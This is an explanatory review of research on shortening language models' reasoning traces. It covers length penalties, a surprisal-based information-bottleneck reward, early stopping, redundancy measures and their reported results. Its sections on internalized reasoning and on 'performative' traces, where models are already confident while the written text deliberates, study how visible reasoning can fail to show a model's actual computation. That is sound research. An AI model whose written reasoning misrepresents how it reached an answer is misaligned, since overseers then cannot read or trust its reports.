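# Does shortened reasoning in language models reflect changed computation or only shorter text?

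## What can it mean when a model's reasoning gets shorter?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working before it answers. This working often runs to thousands of tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen3.5-27B wrote an average of 8,003 tokens of reasoning on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. With its thinking mode switched off, its whole response averaged 1,664 tokens.

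Researchers and companies have learned to make reasoning models write far less with little loss of accuracy, but they disagree about what happens inside the model. Some describe the shorter reasoning as a compression that keeps only the information the answer needs. Others suspect that the model has merely stopped padding its sentences or stopped checking its answers, and that its reasoning is no better than before.

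### Tokens, forward passes and traces

A language model produces text one token at a time. Each new token requires a forward pass, which is one run through all the network's layers. The network computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state or activation, at every layer for every token in the text so far. The final layer's vector for the most recent token yields a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and starts the next forward pass.

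A forward pass has a limited number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. For example, to find two numbers with sum 10 and product 21, it may try 5 and 5, get a product of 25, and move on to 3 and 7. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka uses this example to explain that intermediate text works as a scratch pad and also adds computation before the final answer. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) also distinguishes the extra computational steps from the lasting record that later forward passes can read. It adds that the written content may be wrong and that later computation may ignore it.

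This intermediate text is the chain of thought, or trace. *Efficient Inference for Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) dates the breakthrough to OpenAI's o1 of late 2024, which combined chain-of-thought prompting, a technique from 2022, with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, was rewarded only for a correct answer, which a program can verify, and for following a format, not for the trace itself. Its traces were hard to read and mixed several languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers of the successor model added example traces in a conversational style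 and trained for consistency of language. Developers can therefore adjust the wording of a trace as a matter of style, so a change of wording may not reflect a change of reasoning.

Long traces are slow and expensive to generate because their forward passes must run one after another and the hardware keeps vectors in memory for every token. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, although customers cannot see them, and says their number ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a price of $50 per million output tokens, so 20,000 reasoning tokens cost $1. Some of this reasoning adds little, since Zhu and Li (2025) note in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* that the first solution in a trace is usually already right.

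### Ways of shortening a trace

The simplest way to shorten a model's reasoning is with a prompt that asks for brevity, sets a token budget or requests a bare draft. According to Zhu and Li, models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning often keep reasoning when told to skip to the answer, while models that learned from examples consistently follow the instruction. Commercial models also come with a trained effort setting. OpenAI's ranges from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and Anthropic offers a similar control over how many tokens its Claude models use.

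A length penalty changes the training reward for attempt *i* to R′ᵢ = Rᵢ + Lᵢ, where Rᵢ rewards a correct answer and Lᵢ lowers the score of longer outputs. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the simplest version, which gives zero reward to any response over a fixed limit. They cut the output of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 by over 70% with no loss of accuracy.

Fine-tuning can shorten reasoning by training a model on concise traces, which are either selected or rewritten. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) added a length penalty after fine-tuning and shortened responses by 28% for Qwen3-8B and 40% for the larger Qwen3-32B, while accuracy fell by up to 2.5 points. Steering changes a model's hidden states during generation and leaves its weights unchanged. Most steering methods push the hidden states away from patterns associated with overthinking, but *Efficient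 Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) identifies a region where efficient reasoning is concentrated and moves states back into it when they drift out.

Few of these methods determine what kind of shortening results. A model gets the same reward for a correct answer under the limit whether it saved tokens on politeness, checking or arithmetic. Early exit is an exception, because a program interrupts the trace once a confidence signal crosses a threshold, so the model reasons as before but stops sooner. *The Halt Vector* (2026) mentions one such system that saved roughly 24% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. Traces can also shrink when no one is trying to shorten them. *Reasoning Shift* found that Qwen3.5-27B's average on MATH-500 fell from 8,003 reasoning tokens to 3,762 in a test with long inputs.

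### Four accounts of one short trace

Take the product 17 × 24. A long trace might run as follows.

> Okay, let me work through this carefully. 17 × 24 is 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4. 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408. Let me double-check the other way round. 24 × 10 = 240, 24 × 7 = 168, and 240 + 168 = 408. Great, that matches.

There are at least four ways to make it shorter and still arrive at 408.

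| Account | Short trace | What became of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Wording cut | 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408. 24 × 10 = 240, 24 × 7 = 168, 240 + 168 = 408. | The pleasantries are gone and every step remains |
| Earlier stopping | Okay, let me work through this carefully. 17 × 24 is 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4. 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408. | The check never takes place |
| Step selection | 17 × 25 − 17 = 425 − 17 = 408. | A shorter route replaces the longer one |
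| Internalization | 408 | The network multiplies in its hidden states |

A wording cut changes only how the reasoning is phrased. Stopping earlier removes a check that could have caught an error, though it does no harm here because the first total was right. Step selection comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by better reasoning, since the model reaches the result in fewer steps and keeps the ones it needs. Under internalization, the model still does the work but doesn't write it out, so nobody can read it.

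In their survey, Liu, Wu and colleagues make a related distinction between methods that make the written chain more compact and methods that move reasoning into hidden representations. They classify methods by design, which does not establish what a given model learns to do. For example, an ordinary length penalty counts as a method for compacting the written chain, but a model trained with one might learn to do some of its arithmetic without writing it out.

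A short text does not always show how the model reached its answer. A bare "408" could come from a multiplication in the hidden states, from a product the network memorized in training, or from a lucky guess. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares traces of several models on the same problem. To verify that 420,261 divided by 101 is 4,161, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote out two partial products, 404,000 and 16,261, and added them. GPT-6 Astra wrote the division, the result and the word "yes". Luo and colleagues interpret such passages as elementary steps that Astra resolves internally. They may be right, but a model that skipped the check could have written the same line.

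Sometimes the deleted steps mattered. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) describes a mathematics problem in which the word "smallest" imposes a constraint. The small model Qwen3-4B correctly answered −9 when it had room for 61 words of visible working, but answered 9 under stronger pressure to answer directly. Its hidden states did not make up for the missing working in the second case. In another example from the paper, Qwen3-4B solved a problem with thinking mode off by writing 84 words of algebra in its answer. Counting only the tokens in the official trace would have wrongly recorded no reasoning.

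More than one account can apply to the same model, or even to the same line of reasoning. A model might drop pleasantries throughout, skip the check on easy products and find a shortcut on some of the others. If the trace in the step-selection row read "17 × 25 − 17 = 408", without the 425, it would combine a better route with a little internalization. Even the long trace leaves some computation to the hidden states, since it doesn't show how 17 × 4 became 68.

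Changes in wording are hard to separate from changes in reasoning steps. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" often mark a turn in the reasoning, and that traces with more of them tend to be longer. A model that no longer writes "Wait", which looks like filler, may also no longer begin the check that used to follow it.

### What "policy" means here

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model's probability for each next token, given the question and everything it has written so far. Any change in the output is therefore a change of policy, whether the model only trims its wording or switches to a new method of multiplication. Asking whether the reasoning has changed requires a coarser definition. Here, a computation policy is a rule for choosing which steps to take and when to stop, based on the problem and the progress so far.

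The long trace above fits a rule like this: split the second factor into tens and units, multiply and add, redo the product from the other side, and stop if the totals agree. Cutting only the wording does not change this rule. Step selection replaces the splitting with a quicker method. Internalization may keep the same sequence of steps and change only where they take place.

Earlier stopping causes the most confusion. It changes the policy, because the rule now ends at the first total. But the model writes the same tokens up to "408" as it would have before, and none of them accomplishes more. The model gets more correct answers per token only because it writes fewer tokens. So showing that training changed a model's computation policy does not show that the model reasons any better per token. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly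 criticizes existing methods for mainly controlling how long a model thinks and leaving its strategy implicit.

It also matters whether the stopping point depends on the problem. A cap that ends every trace after 100 tokens is a stopping rule only in a weak sense, because it applies whether or not the model has found an answer.

### Why "less computation" decides nothing

A model with a shorter trace computes less, but that doesn't settle what the shortening means. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. For a model with 14 billion parameters, that is about 2.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so a trace that is 1,000 tokens shorter saves about 2.8 × 10¹³ operations.

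(The rule is approximate. It leaves out the cost of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, and it goes wrong for networks that use only some of their weights on each token. It also goes wrong for networks that use the same weights more than once. Raschka describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that sends every token through its 22 blocks of layers twice, so a count based on parameters alone understates the work.)

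But the amount of computation saved by cutting a token hardly depends on what the token was. "Okay, let me work through this carefully" takes about nine forward passes, and nine tokens of the check take nearly the same amount of computation. Even a purely cosmetic cut therefore removes real computation. Internalization also reduces the total number of operations, though the hidden states behind a lone "408" may do more useful work than before. Since the model does less computation under all four accounts, the question of whether its computation has changed must be about something more specific: which intermediate results the network computes, in what order, and whether it computes them in the text or in its hidden states.

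A typical paper on shortening reports the average number of tokens and the share of correct answers, before and after. All four short traces for 17 × 24 would show up as fewer tokens at unchanged accuracy, so these two figures alone are not enough to determine which of the four accounts, or what blend of them, explains the 70% reduction that Liu, Dong and colleagues achieved.

At equal accuracy, GPT-6 Astra uses fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as having a reduced "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". A model with less propensity to write might only be leaving out text that never contributed to its answers, whereas a model with less need to write either does the reasoning in its hidden states or needs less reasoning. Raschka thinks the most likely explanation is that a more capable model makes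 fewer mistakes and backtracks less, and he points out that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance. He may well be right, but a plot of accuracy against tokens can't distinguish his explanation from the others.

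## What does it mean to say that compression keeps what matters?

Testing the claim that a shorter trace keeps the information that matters requires defining "information" and "matters". *Reasoning as Compression* (Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi, 2026) offers the most exact definition. It treats a trace as a message that should carry whatever the model needs for its answer but cannot get from the prompt, and turns this idea into a reward for reinforcement learning.

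### The information bottleneck

In information theory, the surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, surprisal is measured in nats, and an outcome with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of about 0.7 nats. The entropy H(A) of a variable A is its average surprisal. The mutual information I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) is the amount by which knowing B reduces the entropy of A on average.

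Suppose a test consists of eight equally likely multiplication problems with different answers. Before reading the trace, an observer has log 8, or about 2.1 nats, of uncertainty about which problem the model received. A trace that mentions both factors removes all of this uncertainty, so it carries 2.1 nats of information about the prompt. If the model writes only "Let me think" for every problem, the trace carries no information about the prompt.

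The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, is a method for finding an intermediate variable Z that reveals little about an input X and much about a target Y. For a reasoning model, X is the prompt, Z is the trace and Y is the correct answer. The method minimizes

I(X;Z) − μ I(Y;Z),

where μ sets how much a gain in predicting the answer is worth. It also assumes that X, Y and Z form a Markov chain, Y ↔ X ↔ Z, which means that the trace adds nothing about the answer for someone who already knows the prompt.

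Massoli and colleagues argue that language models violate this assumption. A model can read both the prompt and the trace while it writes its answer, through a mechanism called attention, and the trace changes which answer it gives. The ordinary objective also rewards a trace for repeating information in the prompt. A trace that only copies the question carries a great deal of information about the answer, but it is useless to a model that can already read the question.

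Their remedy, the conditional information bottleneck, treats the prompt as side information that the model always has. It maximizes

I(Z;Y|X) − β I(X;Z).

The sufficiency of the trace, I(Z;Y|X), measures the information it adds about the answer when the prompt is already known. Its minimality, I(X;Z), measures the information it shares with the prompt and is treated as a penalty. Copying the question into the trace therefore adds nothing to sufficiency but still increases the penalty.

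### From the objective to a reward

Neither quantity can be computed for real traces, so Massoli and colleagues replace both with bounds. Their lower bound on sufficiency is the average log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer given the prompt and the trace. They then replace this log probability with a program's check of the answer, which after rescaling gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

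The cost is harder, because I(X;Z) depends on how probable a trace is across all possible prompts. As a stand-in they use a frozen base model Q, a Qwen2.5 model without instruction tuning, which reads the trace but not the prompt. This gives the upper bound

I(X;Z) ≤ E[−log Q(Z)] − H(Z|X),

where E is the average over prompts and traces. The final reward for a trace with tokens z₁ to z_T is

R = 1[correct] + β Σ log Q(z_t | earlier tokens of the trace).

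Log probabilities are negative, so each token lowers the reward by β times its surprisal under the base model.

The objective no longer includes the entropy term H(Z|X), and dropping it is what creates the pressure to write less. If a model ignored the prompt and rambled exactly as the base model does, its trace would carry no information about the prompt, and the two terms of the original bound would cancel however long the trace was. The original objective therefore does not penalize length itself. Massoli and colleagues leave the entropy term to the entropy bonus that some reinforcement-learning algorithms include, but they list no such bonus among their training settings.

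An ordinary length penalty is a special case of this reward. If Q gave the same probability to all N tokens in the vocabulary, each token would contribute log N, and the penalty for a trace of T tokens would be β T log N. With a vocabulary of 150,000, each token contributes about 11.9 nats, whether it is "Hmm" or "408". The paper calls this a "flat tax" on computation. A base model that predicts poorly has nearly the same effect, because its probabilities are close to uniform.

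Penalties for missing a target length also fit the framework, with a different choice of Q, because one can turn almost any penalty g(Z) into a distribution proportional to exp(−g(Z)). The framework can therefore accommodate nearly every existing method, but that is no reason to prefer surprisal to other penalties, and only experiments can provide one.

### Does surprise mark what matters?

In an invented trace of 100 tokens, 60 are predictable and have a surprisal of 0.5 nats each, which corresponds to a probability of about 61%. The other 40 are informative and have a surprisal of 4 nats each, or a probability of about 2%. The total surprisal of the trace is 30 + 160 = 190 nats.

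| Cut | Saved under surprisal | Saved at a flat 1.9 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 20 predictable tokens | 10 nats | 38 nats |
| 5 informative tokens | 20 nats | 9.5 nats |

Deleting five informative tokens reduces the surprisal penalty twice as much as deleting twenty predictable ones. Under a flat per-token penalty with the same total, deleting the twenty predictable tokens would give the larger reduction. The method is meant to remove filler and keep the reasoning, but its penalty alone gives the strongest incentive to delete informative tokens, and only the correctness reward counteracts this.

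That protection is usually strong. Massoli and colleagues set β to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for mild compression and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for stronger compression. At the mild setting, removing 20 nats adds 0.001 to the reward, so cutting the five informative tokens raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But the protection depends on some attempts being wrong. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares sixteen attempts at the same prompt. If all sixteen are correct, they receive the same correctness reward, and training favors whichever trace has the lowest total surprisal. Massoli and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may fall on reasoning the answer depends on, and they cite their accuracy results as evidence that the balance works.

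What counts as predictable also depends on Q, which is not conditioned on the question. In a trace for 17 × 24, the numbers 17 and 24 are hard to predict at first mention, so they incur a large penalty, but they are easy to predict when repeated. This discourages restating the problem, as the theory intends. "340" is easy to predict after "17 × 20 =" if the base model can do the multiplication. In a stock phrase such as "Let me reconsider", nearly all the penalty falls on the beginning, so dropping the last word reduces it very little, and a substantial reduction requires omitting the whole phrase. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) uses the same predictability to merge frequent phrases into single tokens. This shortens only the wording, since the model still expresses every step.

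Surprising text can be useless, like a sudden remark about the weather, and predictable text can be necessary, like the "68" after "17 × 4 =" in a calculation. *IAPO* (2026) therefore scores each token by how much it reduces uncertainty about the final answer, given the question and the earlier tokens. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "matters", although the scores are not independent, because removing one token may change the value of later ones.

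Other methods shorten a finished trace according to entropy, but their developers disagree about whether to keep the high-entropy (less predictable) or low-entropy (more predictable) parts. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares both choices with deleting sentences at random. Six open models had to answer mathematics problems, logic puzzles and science questions from what was left of their own traces. Neither choice reliably beat random deletion. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b retained 78–90% of its full-trace accuracy when at least half of the trace was deleted and the remaining sentences were chosen at random. It retained 40–79% when the most predictable sentences were kept and 60–89% when the least predictable were kept.

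When the researchers selected single tokens instead of sentences, keeping the predictable ones seemed to help, but only in mathematics. They traced the effect to numbers, which are easy to predict in a calculation and make up much of its content. The experiment shortened finished text without training a model, so it does not rule out using a reward that also checks the answer. It does show that predictability alone is a poor guide to which text a model can do without.

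### When the prompt already fixes the answer

A deeper problem with the definition of sufficiency is that every trace scores zero when the prompt determines the answer. Sufficiency, I(Z;Y|X), cannot exceed H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the prompt is known. For 17 × 24 there is no uncertainty, so a careful calculation and a string of dots both have a sufficiency of exactly zero.

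Mathematics problems normally have one correct answer, and the derivation by Massoli and colleagues explicitly assumes this for every prompt. They describe H(Y|X) as the inherent difficulty of the dataset, but under this assumption it is zero for both easy and hard datasets. The objective then reduces to −β I(X;Z), and no trace scores higher than an empty one. Training avoids this outcome because it uses a lower bound, the log probability of the correct answer. This log probability is never above zero, so it is a valid bound on a quantity that equals zero, and raising it makes the model more accurate. The reward is sensible, but it does not measure the quantity in its derivation.

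The ordinary bottleneck has a similar defect. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) proved in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that when the input determines the target, a copy of the target is optimal for every trade-off between compression and prediction. They also showed that this holds approximately when the input nearly determines the target. In the test with eight problems, a bare "408" carries 2.1 nats about the prompt and 2.1 nats about the answer, exactly as much as the full working.

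All these quantities rest on Shannon's theory, which doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that under this theory a deterministic process cannot create information, even though mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms alone. A model with a limited number of layers may gain a lot from seeing the steps of 17 × 24, even though someone with unlimited computing power would gain nothing.

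Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build that limit into the definition. They choose a family V of prediction rules that a given reader is able to apply. The reader's uncertainty is the lowest average surprisal that any rule in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log f(Y given X)].

Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty when the reader receives X. If V contains every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can create usable information. In the paper's example, an encrypted message has as much Shannon information about its topic as the decrypted text, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing about the topic until someone decrypts the message.

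A trace needs a version that leaves out what the reader could already get from the prompt. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed one for a different purpose, the study of what a network's layers represent. Applied to a trace, it becomes

I_V(Z → Y | X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,Z).

Suppose a model gives "408" a probability of 20% when it must answer 17 × 24 immediately, and 99% after it reads the working. The surprisal of the answer falls from 1.61 nats to 0.01, so the working gives this model 1.6 nats of usable information. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a trace can matter even though the prompt alone determines the answer.

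It also makes "what matters" depend on which model reads the trace. The same working gives almost no usable information to a stronger model that can do the multiplication in one forward pass. Training can have the same effect. If a model learns to multiply in its hidden states, it no longer needs the written steps and can drop them without loss. The shorter trace would then keep everything that matters, but because the model had internalized the multiplication.

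The objective cannot measure whether the computation changed, because Z stands for the text and no term refers to hidden states. A correct answer with no reasoning trace earns the highest possible reward, however the network computed it. Evidence about the hidden states has to come from other experiments.

### What happened to accuracy and length

Massoli and colleagues further trained four small reasoning models for 150 steps, using only mathematics. Two were DLER models, whose reasoning Liu, Dong and colleagues had already shortened with a fixed length limit. The table shows average accuracy and tokens per trace on five mathematics tests: MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The base model Q had 1.5 billion parameters in the first three rows and 7 billion in the last.

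| Model | Before | Mild compression | Stronger compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 44.8%, 6,747 | 46.3%, 5,101 | 45.7%, 4,814 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 43.8%, 16,961 | 46.1%, 15,737 | 44.5%, 14,458 |
| DLER-1.5B | 43.7%, 2,799 | 45.0%, 2,621 | 44.2%, 2,484 |
| DLER-7B | 54.4%, 2,468 | 54.5%, 2,076 | 52.9%, 1,640 |

With mild compression, traces became 6–24% shorter and average accuracy did not fall for any model, though some of the gains are fragile. Most of Nemotron's improvement comes from one test, OlympiadBench, where its accuracy rose from 43.8% to 52.7%. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the changes are about as large as the sampling error. Massoli and colleagues put more weight on the consistency of the gains. Mild compression raised accuracy in 25 of 32 combinations of model and test, including tests of science, general knowledge and programming.

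With the 7-billion-parameter base model in place of the smaller one, DeepScaleR's traces averaged 3,370 tokens at 44.7% accuracy. They were half their original length and 30% shorter than with the smaller base model at the stronger setting. This is a little puzzling, because a better predictor should assign most text a higher probability, which would make the penalty smaller at the same β. The paper attributes the result to the stronger base model's better estimates of redundancy, but β was never retuned for that model, and no experiment separates the effect of better estimates from the effect of the penalty's size.

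The larger base model also helped when output was strictly limited. With a cap of 2,000 tokens, the retrained DLER-1.5B solved 21% of AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt, compared with 11% for the original. With more room, the original averaged 3,478 tokens on that test and the retrained model averaged 2,504, so the cap must have interrupted many of the original's attempts. The retrained model probably scored higher at least partly because it finished more often.

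### A flat price at the same length

Extra training on mathematics might raise accuracy regardless of how tokens are penalized. Massoli and colleagues therefore also trained DeepScaleR-1.5B and DLER-1.5B with a uniform penalty, at four strengths each, tuning the other settings separately for every run. They compared each surprisal-trained model with the uniform-penalty version closest in average length.

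| Comparison | Before | Uniform penalty | Surprisal penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, mild | 48.1%, 6,959 | 46.0%, 5,224 | 49.9%, 5,113 | +3.9 points |
| DeepScaleR, stronger | 48.1%, 6,959 | 46.0%, 5,224 | 48.8%, 4,870 | +2.8 points |
| DLER-1.5B, mild | 47.7%, 2,937 | 47.0%, 2,813 | 48.6%, 2,789 | +1.6 points |

DeepScaleR scores 49.9% here, compared with 46.3% in the earlier table, and the two tables use different tests. According to the paper's appendix, the second set leaves out Minerva, on which these models do badly, and includes GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, although the paper's summary labels both sets as mathematics. The "Before" column averages the paper's separate results for the same five tests. For DeepScaleR under mild compression, a little over half of the 3.9-point difference between the two penalties is accuracy lost under the uniform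 penalty, and the rest is accuracy gained under the surprisal penalty.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the choice of penalty matters, and the advantage appears on every test. However, the paper describes the lengths as matched to within about 1%, which is true only of DLER. The gaps for DeepScaleR are 2% and 7%, though they don't favor the surprisal-trained models, whose outputs are shorter. The lengths also match only on average. Under mild compression, the surprisal-trained DeepScaleR wrote 13% more than its uniform-penalty counterpart on AIME 2024 and 24% less on GPQA.

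The largest difference, 6.6 points, is on GPQA, and shortening can't fully explain it. Under a much weaker uniform penalty, DeepScaleR's GPQA traces shrank only from 7,445 to 7,257 tokens, but accuracy still fell from 36.5% to 32.3%, so something else about that training run hurt the model. On the four mathematics tests alone, the advantages are about 3.3, 2.6 and 1.6 points.

The results for the uniform-penalty models have no error estimates. Three of the DeepScaleR versions have nearly equal average lengths, between 6,664 and 6,872 tokens, but their accuracies range from 46.9% to 48.1%, so small changes in training can shift accuracy by about a point. The two DeepScaleR advantages are clearly larger than that. DLER's 1.6-point advantage is less certain, and neither penalty shortened its traces by more than about 5%.

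### Fewer hesitations, and three sample traces

Massoli and colleagues examined what was removed from the text by counting phrases that often accompany redundant reasoning, such as "Wait", "Let me check", "Alternatively" and "I made a mistake", in 1,432 paired outputs from the uniform-penalty and surprisal-trained models. Under mild compression, the count per output fell from 64.8 to 34.2 for DeepScaleR and from 24.4 to 9.5 for DLER. The counts per 1,000 tokens also fell, by 38.5% and 50% respectively, so the traces lost a larger share of these phrases than of their other text.

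But this count uses different uniform-penalty models from the matched-length comparison. It uses the most accurate versions, whose traces were about as long as before training. DeepScaleR's averaged 6,763 tokens, against 6,959 before training, and DLER's averaged 2,995, slightly more than before. The count therefore compares a shortened model with one that is close to its original length. A uniform penalty strong enough to produce equally short traces might have removed just as many hesitations. DeepScaleR also wrote more of these phrases under the stronger compression setting (42.2) than under the mild one, so the count does not consistently fall as compression increases.

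A missing phrase is also hard to interpret. In DLER, over 90% of the reduction came from words such as "Wait", "Hold on", "Actually" and "Hmm". Explicit announcements of a check fell only from 0.23 to 0.20 per output. The model may have reconsidered much less often, or it may sometimes have reconsidered without writing "Wait" first.

The paper prints three pairs of traces, which point to different accounts. One problem gives a right-angled triangle with sin R = 2/5 and asks for sin T. The original model's trace goes through the diagram's code, labels the sides and uses Pythagoras' theorem to find the missing side, √21. The retrained model's trace uses the fact that the two angles add up to 90 degrees, so sin T = cos R = √(1 − 4/25) = √21/5, and finishes in 154 tokens. Massoli and colleagues interpret this as a shift to a more elegant method. It is a fair example of step selection, but the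 change is smaller than it looks, because the formula for cos R is Pythagoras' theorem in another form and both methods subtract 4 from 25.

Another problem asks for the two-digit number whose cube is 912,673. The original model computes 98³, finds it too large, tries 97³ and then checks the result, using 965 tokens. The retrained model uses 210 tokens and states that the cube root is about 97, "since 97³ = 912,673". Its text contains no search and, like a bare "408", does not show how the network found the number.

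The last problem asks for the greatest perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 8 and a third side of whole-number length. Both models find that the third side must be less than 16. The original model then checks 15 against all the inequalities, while the retrained model goes straight to the answer, an example of earlier stopping. The retrained model still writes out 8 + x > 8 and remarks that it is always true, so some redundancy remains. It also drops the conversational openings in all three traces. These are examples the researchers selected, so they show that each kind of change can occur, but not how often.

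### Other definitions of redundancy

Some researchers define redundancy by where a step falls relative to the answer, rather than by surprisal. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes two principles for its method, LC-R1. Brevity means the model stops as soon as it has found the correct answer, and sufficiency means it omits no step it needs to get there. This notion of sufficiency is practical and isn't based on mutual information.

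During training, a small extra model cuts each trace at the first appearance of the correct answer. LC-R1 learns from these cut traces. It receives a bonus for ending its thinking at the cut, proportional to the amount of text removed, and a penalty of −1 for ending before the correct answer appears. Another reward favors shorter correct outputs. Finding the cut requires the correct answer, so a model solving a new problem has to determine when to stop without it.

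LC-R1 shortened the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 by 46% on average, with a 1.8% relative loss of accuracy. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 52% and 2.1%. The share of thinking up to the first correct answer rose from 59% to 97% in the larger model, so it almost entirely stopped thinking past that answer. On the mathematics tests where Cheng and colleagues measured this share, about 41% of the original thinking came after the answer, but outputs shrank by 53%, so some of the text before the answer must have been cut too.

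*Reconsidering Overthinking* (Zhen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) penalizes two kinds of redundancy separately. External redundancy is the fraction of the output that follows the first correct answer. Internal redundancy is repetition before that point, measured by the similarity in meaning between neighboring stretches of text. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, which is then multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 for each kind of redundancy. A correct trace with the original 1.5-billion-parameter model's average redundancy on MATH-500 would keep about 8% of its reward, compared with about 90% for one with the trained model's averages.

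Penalizing only external redundancy made outputs shorter at first and then longer again, because a model can reduce the fraction of text after the answer by writing more before it. With both penalties, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces became 41% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose on all three mathematics tests. Multiplying the reported averages suggests that roughly 90% of the tokens removed on MATH-500 had come after the first correct answer, compared with about 70% on the harder AIME 2024.

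Zhen and colleagues then removed the two kinds of redundancy one after the other from DeepScaleR-1.5B. Training away most of the text after the answer left accuracy nearly unchanged on all three tests. Compressing the text before the answer as well lowered accuracy, most of all on AIME 2024. The same pattern appeared in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. So the large savings with little loss of accuracy come from stopping earlier. The reasoning before the answer can also be shortened, but this soon starts to remove steps that the model needs.

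Massoli and colleagues do not report how much of their reduction in length came from text after the first correct answer. Earlier stopping probably accounts for a good part of it, because their training started from some of the same models and their sample traces lose the same kind of checking. Stopping every trace a little sooner would not explain why surprisal-trained models beat uniform-penalty models at similar average length. Selecting which steps to keep would explain it, but so would using fewer words per step, which leaves more room for the same steps, or choosing better when to stop, with longer traces on AIME 2024 and shorter ones on GPQA.

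## How much of a long trace is surplus to begin with?

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning but would give the same answer if stopped after 600. Training it to stop sooner could then remove up to 400 tokens without lowering accuracy, and its reasoning would be no better than before. Interpreting a 40% reduction therefore requires knowing how much of the original trace came after the model had settled on its answer.

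Cheng and colleagues estimated that about 41% of one model's reasoning on mathematics was surplus, by looking for the first correct answer in the text. But a model may settle on an answer before writing it down, so researchers have also tried to predict the answer from hidden states or extract it by interrupting the trace.

### Predicting the answer from an unfinished trace

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. The first is an attention probe, a small classifier that predicts the final choice from the hidden states of all the tokens so far, with a learned weight for each token. In the second, forced answering, the researchers cut the trace short, closed the thinking section and recorded the probability of each answer letter. In the third, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the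 text of the partial trace and predicted the choice, or answered "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

They tested DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on four-option multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the text reader matched them only later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all the methods started much lower and improved gradually.

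Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident in its answer but the text doesn't show it. In one example, R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order" from four options. A probe assigned over 90% probability to R1's eventual choice before the reasoning began, yet the trace went through all four options three times.

To measure the gap, the researchers divided each trace into twentieths and calculated how quickly each method's accuracy changed along it. They then took the difference between the text reader's rate and the rate of each of the other two methods. A difference near zero means the answer becomes clear from the written text at about the same pace as the model arrives at it.

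| Model and test | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These numbers are differences between slopes, so 0.417 does not mean that 42% of the tokens are surplus. The text reader's instructions also favored "N/A" over an early guess, so it lags partly by design. The paper also reports how often the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level, which is easier to interpret. This happened in 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux (41%) and in 24% of gpt-oss-120b traces. Nearly all the text in those traces looks surplus for the purpose of choosing the letter.

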